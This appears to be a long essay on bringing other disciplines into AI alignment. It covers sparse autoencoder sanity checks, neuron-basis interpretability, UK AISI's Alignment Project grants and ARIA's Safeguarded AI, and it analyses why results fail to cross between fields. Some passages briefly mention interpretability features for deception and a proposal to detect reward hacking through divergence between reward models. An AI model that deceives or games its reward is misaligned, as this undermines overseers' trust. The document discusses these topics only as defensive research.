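Olshausen and Field checked their method on images with known components. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did the same for four autoencoder designs. Their problem was harder, with 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. One design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each example.

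| How often the features occur | Found by TopK | Found by the other three designs |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 99.9% | Almost none |
| Some much more often than others | 43% | 7–9% |

In the second, more realistic case, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but mostly found the common features, so good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether they had found the right ones. This is a problem for safety because a feature for deception might be rare.

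Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random or close to random. These scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for feature interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for precise edits to the model.

One of their baselines was only partly random. It required each feature to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and a feature at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned. The results therefore show that the usual scores don't distinguish a well-learned set of features from a badly learned one, not that trained features are meaningless.

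*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out more broadly that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent signs of a response. These appeared because the analysis, which was common at the time, did not correct for making many comparisons at once. Before autoencoders became popular, researchers who used probes on language models had already learned to compare their results with random representations, so this control was available within interpretability.

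### Back to neurons

By late 2026 some researchers doubted that the problem needed sparse coding. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce.

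Cammarata's explanation is that a neuron comes to detect more things through small, related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think they were unrelated. In the image model that supplied the most famous examples, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

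Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. This is a problem of construct validity, and a second group with a stricter definition could get a much lower figure from the same neurons.

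*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still do unrelated jobs at different times.

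*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested how many neurons matter at any moment. In one model made up of many specialised parts, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in those parts increased the prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would respond to a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy. It would be harder to tell a passage that activates a neuron for Colorado from one about Utah. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

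inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can read that many neurons one by one, however clear each of them is. The post does not test the claim that 90% have one main job, which its authors plan to do next.

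Unlike learned features, which may differ from one autoencoder to another, neurons are the same for everyone who studies a given model. They also need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Most interpretability tools still use learned features or directions, but researchers can now compare these with neurons on the same tasks.

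## A government fund that recruits other disciplines

Few researchers happen to combine two fields as Trenton Bricken combined neuroscience and AI. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), pays specialists from other disciplines to work on alignment and gives them a contact who already knows the field.

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, quotes one backer who hoped to "attract brilliant minds from other fields". The government's official call, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

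### An agenda sorted by discipline

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* sorts its questions under eleven headings to help applicants find their own field. Six are academic subjects: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, and cognitive science. The other five are closer to topics that AI researchers already study: guarantees in reinforcement learning, interpretability, benchmark design, methods for training and testing finished models, and AI control.

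The agenda deliberately favours areas that UK AISI thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". That can hardly apply to every heading, since interpretability was already the largest topic among AI safety papers, but AISI may have had particular questions in mind. Some areas also get much more detail than others. AISI says this mostly reflects what its own teams and collaborators had worked on, not the areas' importance. Debate is one of the detailed areas, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was the first author of the 2018 debate proposal.

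UK AISI's alignment team argues that some problems are neglected because researchers find it hard to tell which matter most, so they choose ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. The team proposes starting from a sketch of a safety case and looking at what each claim in it requires. If the sketch relies on human raters recognising a misleading answer, for instance, a psychologist may be the best person to test whether they can.

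UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* addresses how to design evaluations when raters have limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. Adding raters reduces only some of the resulting errors. If 100 raters make independent errors of about 10 points each, their average will be off by only about 1 point. But if they all overrate confident answers by 5 points, the average for those answers will be about 5 points too high however many raters the developer hires.

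### Which of the five disciplines it names

Control theory, measurement theory, reliability engineering and inverse problems do not appear in any of the eleven headings, though related questions appear under other names. Mechanism design has its own section on the economics page.

| Discipline | In a heading or section title? | Where related questions appear |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | Yes, as a section | Economics and game theory |
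| Control theory | No | Learning theory |
| Measurement theory | No | Benchmark design, cognitive science |
| Reliability engineering | No | Learning theory |
| Inverse problems | No | Learning theory |

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether a few well-timed corrections during training are enough or whether training needs continuous feedback control. It also asks whether a theory could predict if training will recover from a disturbance, such as corrupted data, or diverge. AISI lists this second question among those on which it knows of no prior work. That may be true for neural networks, but control engineers have long studied the same question in other systems, where they call it stability. A control engineer who scanned the headings would probably miss the question and might mistakenly open the one on AI control instead.

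The usefulness of control theory depends partly on what training is like. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* describes a possible world called Basinland, in which training has many basins of attraction. A model that starts near a good basin would settle into aligned behaviour, with help from automated methods, much as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the lowest point. Finding the edges of such basins is a familiar task in control theory. The post also describes a harsher world, in which developers would need a far deeper science of intelligence and tighter limits on deployment.

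The same learning theory page includes a problem about identifiability, although it doesn't present it as an inverse problem. The task is to work out when the available data could determine a reward function that captures what people care about, and how many examples this would take. If the data cannot determine it, researchers might still find upper and lower limits on the reward that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. For example, if the data show that one action is worth between 2 and 5 and another between −1,000 and 8, a cautious agent could reject the second without knowing its exact value.

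Two other questions would be familiar to a reliability engineer. Some debate protocols come with a guarantee that holds in all but a small share of cases, and AISI asks how to keep that share small after release and how to limit the harm when the guarantee fails. A share of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million answers. AISI also suggests training two reward models on different features and checking whether a sudden divergence between them gives warning of reward hacking. The warning would fail if both models had the same flaw, so a common-cause analysis would be a sensible part of the project.

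Applicants could propose work outside the listed questions, so researchers in fields without a heading could still apply. But a specialist in psychometrics or machine reliability had to work out the connection to alignment with little help, whereas an economist could start from a list of problems and references.

### The first round

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in thirteen. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported in February 2026 that the funded projects come from eight countries.

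By then, new backers had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The February announcements describe the £27 million as the total available. A later version of the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, says the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. That would be an average of roughly £450,000 per project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

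AISI says the projects span "mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more", but its announcement does not give the number of grants in each field. The figures therefore show strong interest, but not how much of the money went to people new to alignment.

Some of the conditions were awkward for newcomers. The call was open for six weeks, from late July to 10 September. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists training among costs that grants do not cover, because AISI expects teams to already have the skills they need. A reliability engineer who needed a course on language models would have had to pay for it some other way. But each shortlisted applicant worked for several weeks with a research sponsor from AISI, who could point out a weak connection to alignment before the final application. A separate panel then assessed the proposals,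 so sponsors did not judge work they had helped to shape.

AISI has also reached researchers through their professional meetings. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), a workshop at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, included a discussion of which cognitive science methods alignment research underuses and how to get involved through AISI funding. This could reach people who would never see a funding call on an alignment forum.

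In February the government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August the fund had announced on its website that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grants.

### Three of the funded projects

The fund's clearest recruiting success is a project on mechanism and information design by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues. AISI had cited papers by Bergemann and Morris as starting points in its economics agenda, so the fund attracted two of the people whose results AISI wanted alignment researchers to use.

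One part of their project studies how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time. Another, which they call memory design, studies what it should remember. A developer can delete the highest price a customer would pay from an assistant's memory, whereas a human negotiator can't forget it on request. Customers might then speak more freely, but they would have to repeat their preferences later. The economists want to use such trade-offs to develop principles for developers and policymakers.

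Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and researchers can't easily predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If that still holds for large models, researchers could estimate in advance how likely training is to end in each kind of solution.

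The Stanford project will test the method at a larger scale and examine whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. Predictability alone would not be enough for this, because someone would still have to recognise which solutions are aligned, and a new optimiser does not make that easier.

The third project AISI describes belongs to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is. The research may be valuable, but the grant did not bring in a newcomer, since Bengio was already a leading figure in AI safety and sits on the fund's advisory board.

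### Other ways to recruit

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is one of the Alignment Project's backers and also runs a larger programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has a budget of £59 million and aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

Safeguarded AI has a more specific plan than the Alignment Project. Its theory teams are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can describe part of the world, state what must not happen, and write a proof that a given controller satisfies that rule. A computer can check the proof quickly, even if finding it was hard. For this work, ARIA recruited specialists in dynamical systems, probability and several branches of logic and abstract mathematics.

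Control theory is therefore much closer to the centre of ARIA's programme. One project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, is on supermartingale certificates, a probabilistic counterpart of barrier functions. A simple version assigns each state of the system a non-negative number that, on average, never rises from one step to the next. If the system starts in a state numbered 1 and every unsafe state has a number of at least 100, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 1%. As with barrier functions, this bound applies to the real system only if the description of the world is accurate enough.

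Nora Ammann, whose list of fields for alignment researchers appeared earlier, is now at ARIA and expected the two programmes to complement each other. The Alignment Project can support many unrelated ideas, including some that don't fit ARIA's plan. ARIA can ask specialists to build parts that fit together, but much of their work would lose its purpose if the overall design proved impractical.

A June 2026 call for research on multi-agent safety, worth $10 million, also names mechanism design. Fellowships work on a smaller scale. The PIBBSS fellowship, which Ammann co-founded, pairs researchers from the natural and social sciences with alignment mentors for a few months, which gives newcomers time to learn the subject before they have to propose a large project.

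### How to tell whether the funding works

The best evidence would be a funded result that other alignment researchers later used, for instance to change an experiment or abandon a design. The work on memory design might lead a developer to shorten how long its assistant keeps personal information. Carefully showing that an established theorem does not apply to language models would also count, if it stopped others from relying on that theorem.

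AISI monitors projects through monthly calls with the research sponsor, payments tied to progress reports and a final report on the findings, according to its guidance. Projects also agree on financial and other measures, which can vary by project. Papers, code, experiments and prototypes are all acceptable products. The monitoring can show whether a team did the work it promised, but the guidance sets no common measure of whether anyone else used that work.

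A final report would also come too early. The recommended length for most projects is 6 to 24 months, so a two-year project that began in February 2026 will not finish until early 2028. Other researchers then need time to find and test the results. Olshausen and Field published their work on sparse coding 27 years before Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to a language model.

The 41 shortlisted proposals that were not among the 60 funded could serve as a comparison group. Suppose that after five years alignment researchers had used results from 18 of the 60 funded projects and 6 of the other 41. The rates would be 30% and 15%. By a standard test, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the true rates were equal. The comparison would also favour the fund, because its assessors had chosen the proposals they thought best. AISI could make the comparison fairer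 in a later round by using a lottery to choose among proposals of similar quality.

ARIA has an easier task in one respect, because its theory teams are making tools for other teams in the same programme and it can observe whether those teams use them. Adoption by an outside laboratory would be stronger evidence that the tools are useful, since teams with the same funder have a reason to use one another's work.

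Recruitment itself is easier to measure. AISI has published its list of awards, so someone could count the lead researchers who had never written about alignment before their grants, then check how many of them are still writing about it two years after the grants end. By this measure, Bergemann and Morris would count for more than LawZero, regardless of which project produced better research.

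## Why results fail to cross between fields

Paying specialists to work on alignment helps most if the main obstacle is that too few of them have tried. But a useful result might stay in its own field for at least four other reasons. Researchers elsewhere may not recognise it because they describe the same problem in different words. They may gain little from work that crosses fields. The result may depend on assumptions that do not hold for AI. Or researchers may reasonably decide that their time is better spent on something else. These reasons call for different remedies. A better search engine would help researchers find work that uses different terms, and a grant would help reward work that crosses fields, but neither would help if the result's assumptions do not hold for AI.

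### Different words for the same problem

The best-known example of an overlooked link comes from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The other reported thick blood and sticky platelets in people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. Combining these findings, without new data, Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

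*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) tested this on 32 patients, who took 12 capsules of fish oil or olive oil a day. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of 11 who took fish oil and one of nine who took olive oil. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for this comparison, but an exact calculation gives about a 12% chance of a split at least this favourable if fish oil did nothing. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

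Whether or not Swanson's paper prompted the trial, two published literatures had together supported a hypothesis that neither contained. People remember this case because it succeeded, so it's hard to know from it how often such links hold up.

Alignment research has similar gaps in vocabulary. For example, AISI asks whether training recovers from a disturbance, and someone searching for that wording could easily miss what control engineers have written about stability.

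Nora Ammann has described a deeper version of the problem, in which knowledge traditions are so far apart that an outsider has to learn many unfamiliar ideas before a result makes sense. Someone who discovers that "stability" is the right search term still has to learn what a state is and why an audit may not reveal it. Ammann proposes that some people specialise in translation. They would search a discipline for knowledge relevant to a particular problem, then restate it in terms that researchers on that problem already use. Translating political philosophy for computer scientists, for example, might mean defining justice mathematically.

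### What cross-field work earns

A researcher who finds a result from a distant field still has to decide whether using it is worth the risk. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined 17.9 million papers to see how unusual combinations of sources fare. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in reference lists, then compared that count with the count after shuffling the citations at random. They treated pairs that were rarer than chance as unusual, and scored each paper on its typical pair and on its more unusual ones.

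A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited after eight years. Papers with highly conventional typical pairs and a few unusual ones became hits 9.1% of the time, but only 6.7% of papers had this mix. The rate was 5.8% for conventional papers without unusual pairs, 5.3% for less conventional papers with them, and 2.1% for papers with neither quality. So an alignment paper might do best if it builds mainly on familiar machine learning and adds one result from, say, reliability engineering.

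These are correlations, which may arise because good researchers are better at writing such papers. The measure is also open to dispute. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) describes another analysis, in which three journals that cover all of science (*Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*) accounted for 9.4% of unusual combinations. A paper may therefore look adventurous partly because it cites famous work in those journals.

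Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They counted only pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to distant pairs:

novelty = Σ (1 − c),

where the sum runs over a paper's new pairs and c measures how far the two journals share the same companions in reference lists. A pair with identical companions adds 0 and a pair with none in common adds 1. About 89% of papers scored zero. The top 1% in each field counted as highly novel.

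Those papers were riskier. Their odds of reaching the top 1% by citations were 57% higher than those of comparable papers with no new pairs, which would turn a 1% chance into about 1.6%. But their odds of being among the least-cited 10%, rather than in the middle, were also 15% higher. In the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year.

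Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of ranking in the top 1% for citations from other fields, but no significant advantage in their own field, even after 15 years. For example, a 2004 paper described putting a slicing tool inside an electron microscope so that researchers could map nerve tissue layer by layer. Nine of the 171 journal pairs in its references were new, and it did not enter the top 1% of biology papers until 2012.

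A control engineer who writes about language models might therefore wait years for readers, and those readers may not include the people who decide on the engineer's promotion. If the same delays apply to alignment, we can learn little from today's citation counts about the work on barrier functions that began to appear in 2024. But alignment researchers read preprints within days, so the delays of 2001 may be a poor guide.

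*Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) also found that papers emphasising new results were cited more than papers that were new in several ways. It used a language model to sort 15,322 papers from *Nature Communications* by whether their theory, methods or results were new. However, nearly all the papers fell into two of the seven possible combinations, and a paper can be new in all three respects without leaving its field.

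Funding follows a similar pattern. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to an Australian grant programme over five years. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and give each chosen field a percentage. From these choices, Bromham and colleagues calculated a score s, which runs from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even mix of very distant ones. The fitted chance of success was

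1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403s)),

which falls from 20.5% at s = 0 to 14.7% at s = 1. The penalty remained after they allowed for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. They could not tell whether reviewers were biased or the proposals were weaker on average.

Later work mostly agrees. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) cites a finding by Seeber and colleagues that interdisciplinary research is less likely to win funding under most models of reviewing. In British grant records, however, researchers funded by more than one research council later won more and larger grants than matched specialists, though they received fewer citations at first. Those records leave out rejected proposals, so interdisciplinary researchers may have had to apply more often.

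Such penalties probably deter specialists in other fields more than they deter alignment researchers, many of whom rely on companies or private donors instead of public grants.

### Separate venues and social circles

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers built their own training programmes, funding networks and forums. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder also pays for much AI safety work.) The researchers did so because universities were slow and, until recently, most academics dismissed worries about existential risk from AI as fringe. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier of AI.

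Outsiders find the alignment research community hard to enter. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher needs to earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They typically answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. A reliability engineer with a relevant theorem would struggle to get the attention of someone who gave any of these answers.

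Ammann suggests that founder effects can make such a situation last. A community's early members bring the subjects they happen to know, and newcomers take less risk by working on what the community already finds interesting. Ammann was writing about effective altruism, a movement closely tied to AI safety, and accepted that many of its favourite subjects deserve their place. Someone could test the idea for alignment by comparing what the field's early members had studied with what later members cite.

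Alignment research is becoming less separate from computer science. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that computer science students are keen to work on safety. But more computer scientists will not necessarily bring more psychometrics or control theory into the field.

### Comparing the cases

One way to choose between the explanations is to look at what happens after a few people introduce a result to another field. Others should adopt it quickly if vocabulary or separate venues had kept it out, but even people who know both fields will use it sparingly if the assumptions are the problem. The last column of the table lists the obstacle that remains in each case. These entries are judgements based on this reasoning, and most cases have more than one cause.

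| Case | Result on offer | Assumption that strains | Uptake by late 2026 | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | Safe strength of corrections when measurements come late | Someone can measure the state and the harm | Barrier functions in a growing number of papers, little on delay | Vocabulary for delay, assumptions for safety guarantees |
| Measurement theory | Checks on what a score reflects | Test-takers are numerous and unrelated | Rapid growth in papers and official guidance | Separate venues |
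| Mechanism design | Rules that make honesty pay | Participants have stable goals and value the payment | Growing for human raters, limited for models | Assumptions |
| Reliability engineering | Limits on what clean tests and backups establish | Tests resemble use | Many studies of shared errors, few formal limits on failure rates | Separate venues, then assumptions |
| Inverse problems | Conditions for a unique and stable answer | The observer knows how goals produce behaviour | Deep work on uniqueness, little on stability | Assumptions |
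| Hazard analysis and safety cases | A systematic search for harm and a case for release | Someone will act on the findings | Safety cases in some company procedures, hazard analysis in a few studies | Scarce time and unproven benefit |
| Paired comparison | A scale built from choices | One scale fits everyone's preferences | Standard in training, but without the older checks | Assumptions, since the checks need repeated judgements |
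| Interactive proofs | A way for a weak judge to check a strong expert | The judge makes no mistakes | A large research topic with no documented use in production | Assumptions |
| Sparse coding | Separate features from mixed signals | Few features are active at once | A standard research tool, now in competition with plain neurons | Assumptions, since real models may not meet the conditions for recovery |

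Measurement theory and mechanism design show the clearest contrast. Several groups adopted item response theory within about two years, using statistical models that psychologists had developed decades earlier, so its assumptions were evidently not the main barrier. Mechanism design had a section in AISI's agenda and attracted leading economists, but researchers still don't know what would count as payment to a model, and introducing more economists to alignment researchers won't answer that question.

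Differences in vocabulary and separate venues cannot explain why alignment research has neglected stability in inverse problems, since people at AI safety organisations knew the subject well enough to prove results on uniqueness. A possible reason is that any estimate of stability starts from an assumption about how an agent turns goals into actions, and the usual assumptions are doubtful.

Weak rewards do not appear in the last column, but that may be a fault of the method. They stop people from attempting projects, so a list of attempts will rarely show their effect.

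### What the successful imports shared

Paired comparison, sparse coding and debate each gave researchers something they could implement. The formula for paired comparison can serve directly as a training objective, sparse coding comes with a quantity to minimise, and the original debate paper included a small game that tested the idea. Researchers could see within one project whether each method did anything useful, even if they couldn't tell whether its assumptions held.

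The same pattern appears within the neglected disciplines. Researchers adopted barrier functions, which can filter a model's next word, sooner than the results on delay, which require dated records from a company that audits and retrains its models. Item response theory can use existing benchmark answers. By contrast, tests for circular preferences and conditions for recovering true features mostly limit what researchers can conclude. Researchers can publish without them, and they seldom make a result look better.

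Trenton Bricken, who knew both fields, helped bring sparse coding into alignment research. No such person was necessary for reward models, because machine-learning researchers already knew the statistics. A team can also combine knowledge from different fields. Uzzi and colleagues found unusual combinations of earlier work in about 50% of papers by three or more authors, compared with 36% of papers by one author.

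Three successes are too few to show that a usable formula causes adoption. Some results that failed to cross between fields probably had a usable formula too, but nobody has compiled a list of the failures.

### The case for neglect

Alignment researchers may be right to leave most of these disciplines alone. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect artificial general intelligence to take off within two years may feel they have no time for writing. They would have even less time to study another discipline, which takes much longer than writing a paper.

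Suppose a researcher has T months in which work can still make a difference and spends L of them learning a new field. To break even, the researcher must afterwards be

T / (T − L)

times as productive. With 24 months left and six spent learning, that means a gain of 33%. With ten years left, a gain of about 5% would be enough. If only one such effort in five leads to anything useful, the successful one has to bring a gain of 167% in the short case and 26% in the long one. Few imports in this field have plausibly done that much for the person who learned them.

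The history of AI gives another reason. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a 2019 essay that general methods of search and learning, given enough computing power, keep overtaking methods built on human expertise. Chess programs that relied on massive search beat those built around an understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical models and then neural networks displaced systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Someone who had spent years refining the specialised theories would have little to show for it. On this view, a safety method that improves automatically as models improve is a better use of research time than a theorem about a simplified system.

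Quick experiments can also replace theory. An aircraft designer needs a proof of stability because a failed test flight may kill someone, but an AI developer can often train a small model overnight and see what happens. Borrowed mathematics can even do harm if it makes people overconfident. For example, a manager might mistake a barrier function's guarantee about a learned score for proof that the model is safe. Finally, specialists from other fields can apply their methods to alignment themselves, as control engineers have begun to do, and they will make fewer beginner's mistakes.

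This argument is a strong reason not to ask every alignment researcher to master five more disciplines, but a much weaker reason to ignore those disciplines' results that take little time to apply. Working out how many clean tests a claim requires takes minutes, and comparing an interpretability method with a random baseline may take a few days. Short timelines also make existing results more valuable, because there is less time to rediscover them.

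Sutton's examples come from tasks with a trustworthy score, such as winning at chess, so it is obvious when a general method overtakes a specialised one. In alignment, researchers often disagree about whether the score can be trusted, and more computing power does not resolve the disagreement. Quick experiments don't resolve it either, because an overnight test cannot reveal a failure it was not built to detect.

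It also matters whether researchers chose to neglect a field. Someone who has never heard of common-cause failure has not weighed the time it would take to study it. They may still have sensibly decided not to search other fields, but only if searching takes a lot of effort.

### Have AI tools made distant work easier to find?

Language models should have made searching much easier. A researcher can describe a problem in ordinary words and ask which other fields have studied it, so knowing the right search term matters less. If vocabulary were the main barrier, researchers should now be using more results from distant fields.

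Some studies find that people read more widely when they use language models. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 246 million visits to a preprint archive. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in 2023, visitors from Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to visitors from Google, and opened less-cited work. Authors who began writing with language models also cited more books, but their references were on average about four months newer. Reading more books might lead alignment researchers to the classic results, though a preference for newer work would make them less likely to find them. The data end in June 2024, before today's much stronger research tools, and do not show whether anyone read more outside their own field.

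Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, measured movement between fields among 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. The share of references to other fields was also 6% higher than the trend predicted. But scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing were already more interdisciplinary before chatbots became common, and Zheng and colleagues do not claim that chatbots caused the change.

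Other evidence points the other way. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) found that papers with more AI-assisted text used to cite a wider range of fields, but that this link weakened substantially after 2023. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers. It found that AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.6% and engagement between scientists by 22%, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Physics World reports that the papers come from six natural sciences and go back to 1980. Much of the AI they used is therefore older than chatbots and served purposes other than finding literature.

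*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from five disciplines and measured how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen papers differed. In computer science, the field nearest to alignment, papers had been growing more alike in vocabulary since 2015. That trend slowed slightly from about 2021, before chatbots were widely available, but did not reverse.

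The tools can also miss important papers from the five disciplines. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani (2026) tested AI tools against a published review of 102 articles on a weather pattern. The tools helped to find and read articles but did not synthesise them effectively. Al Kalbani advises users to check whether older articles or certain publishers' journals are missing. Many classic papers on feedback and mental testing are old and behind paywalls.

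Alignment researchers have drawn more on measurement theory, barrier functions and the study of raters' incentives since 2024, as the vocabulary explanation predicts. But if AI search caused the rise, uptake should have grown most where the fields' vocabularies differ most, and it has not. Alignment researchers still rarely use results on delayed feedback or methods of hazard analysis, while the fastest growth has been in methods that they can run on existing models and data. Public institutes also began to fund and staff some of this work in the same years, which could account for much of the rise even if better search had no effect.
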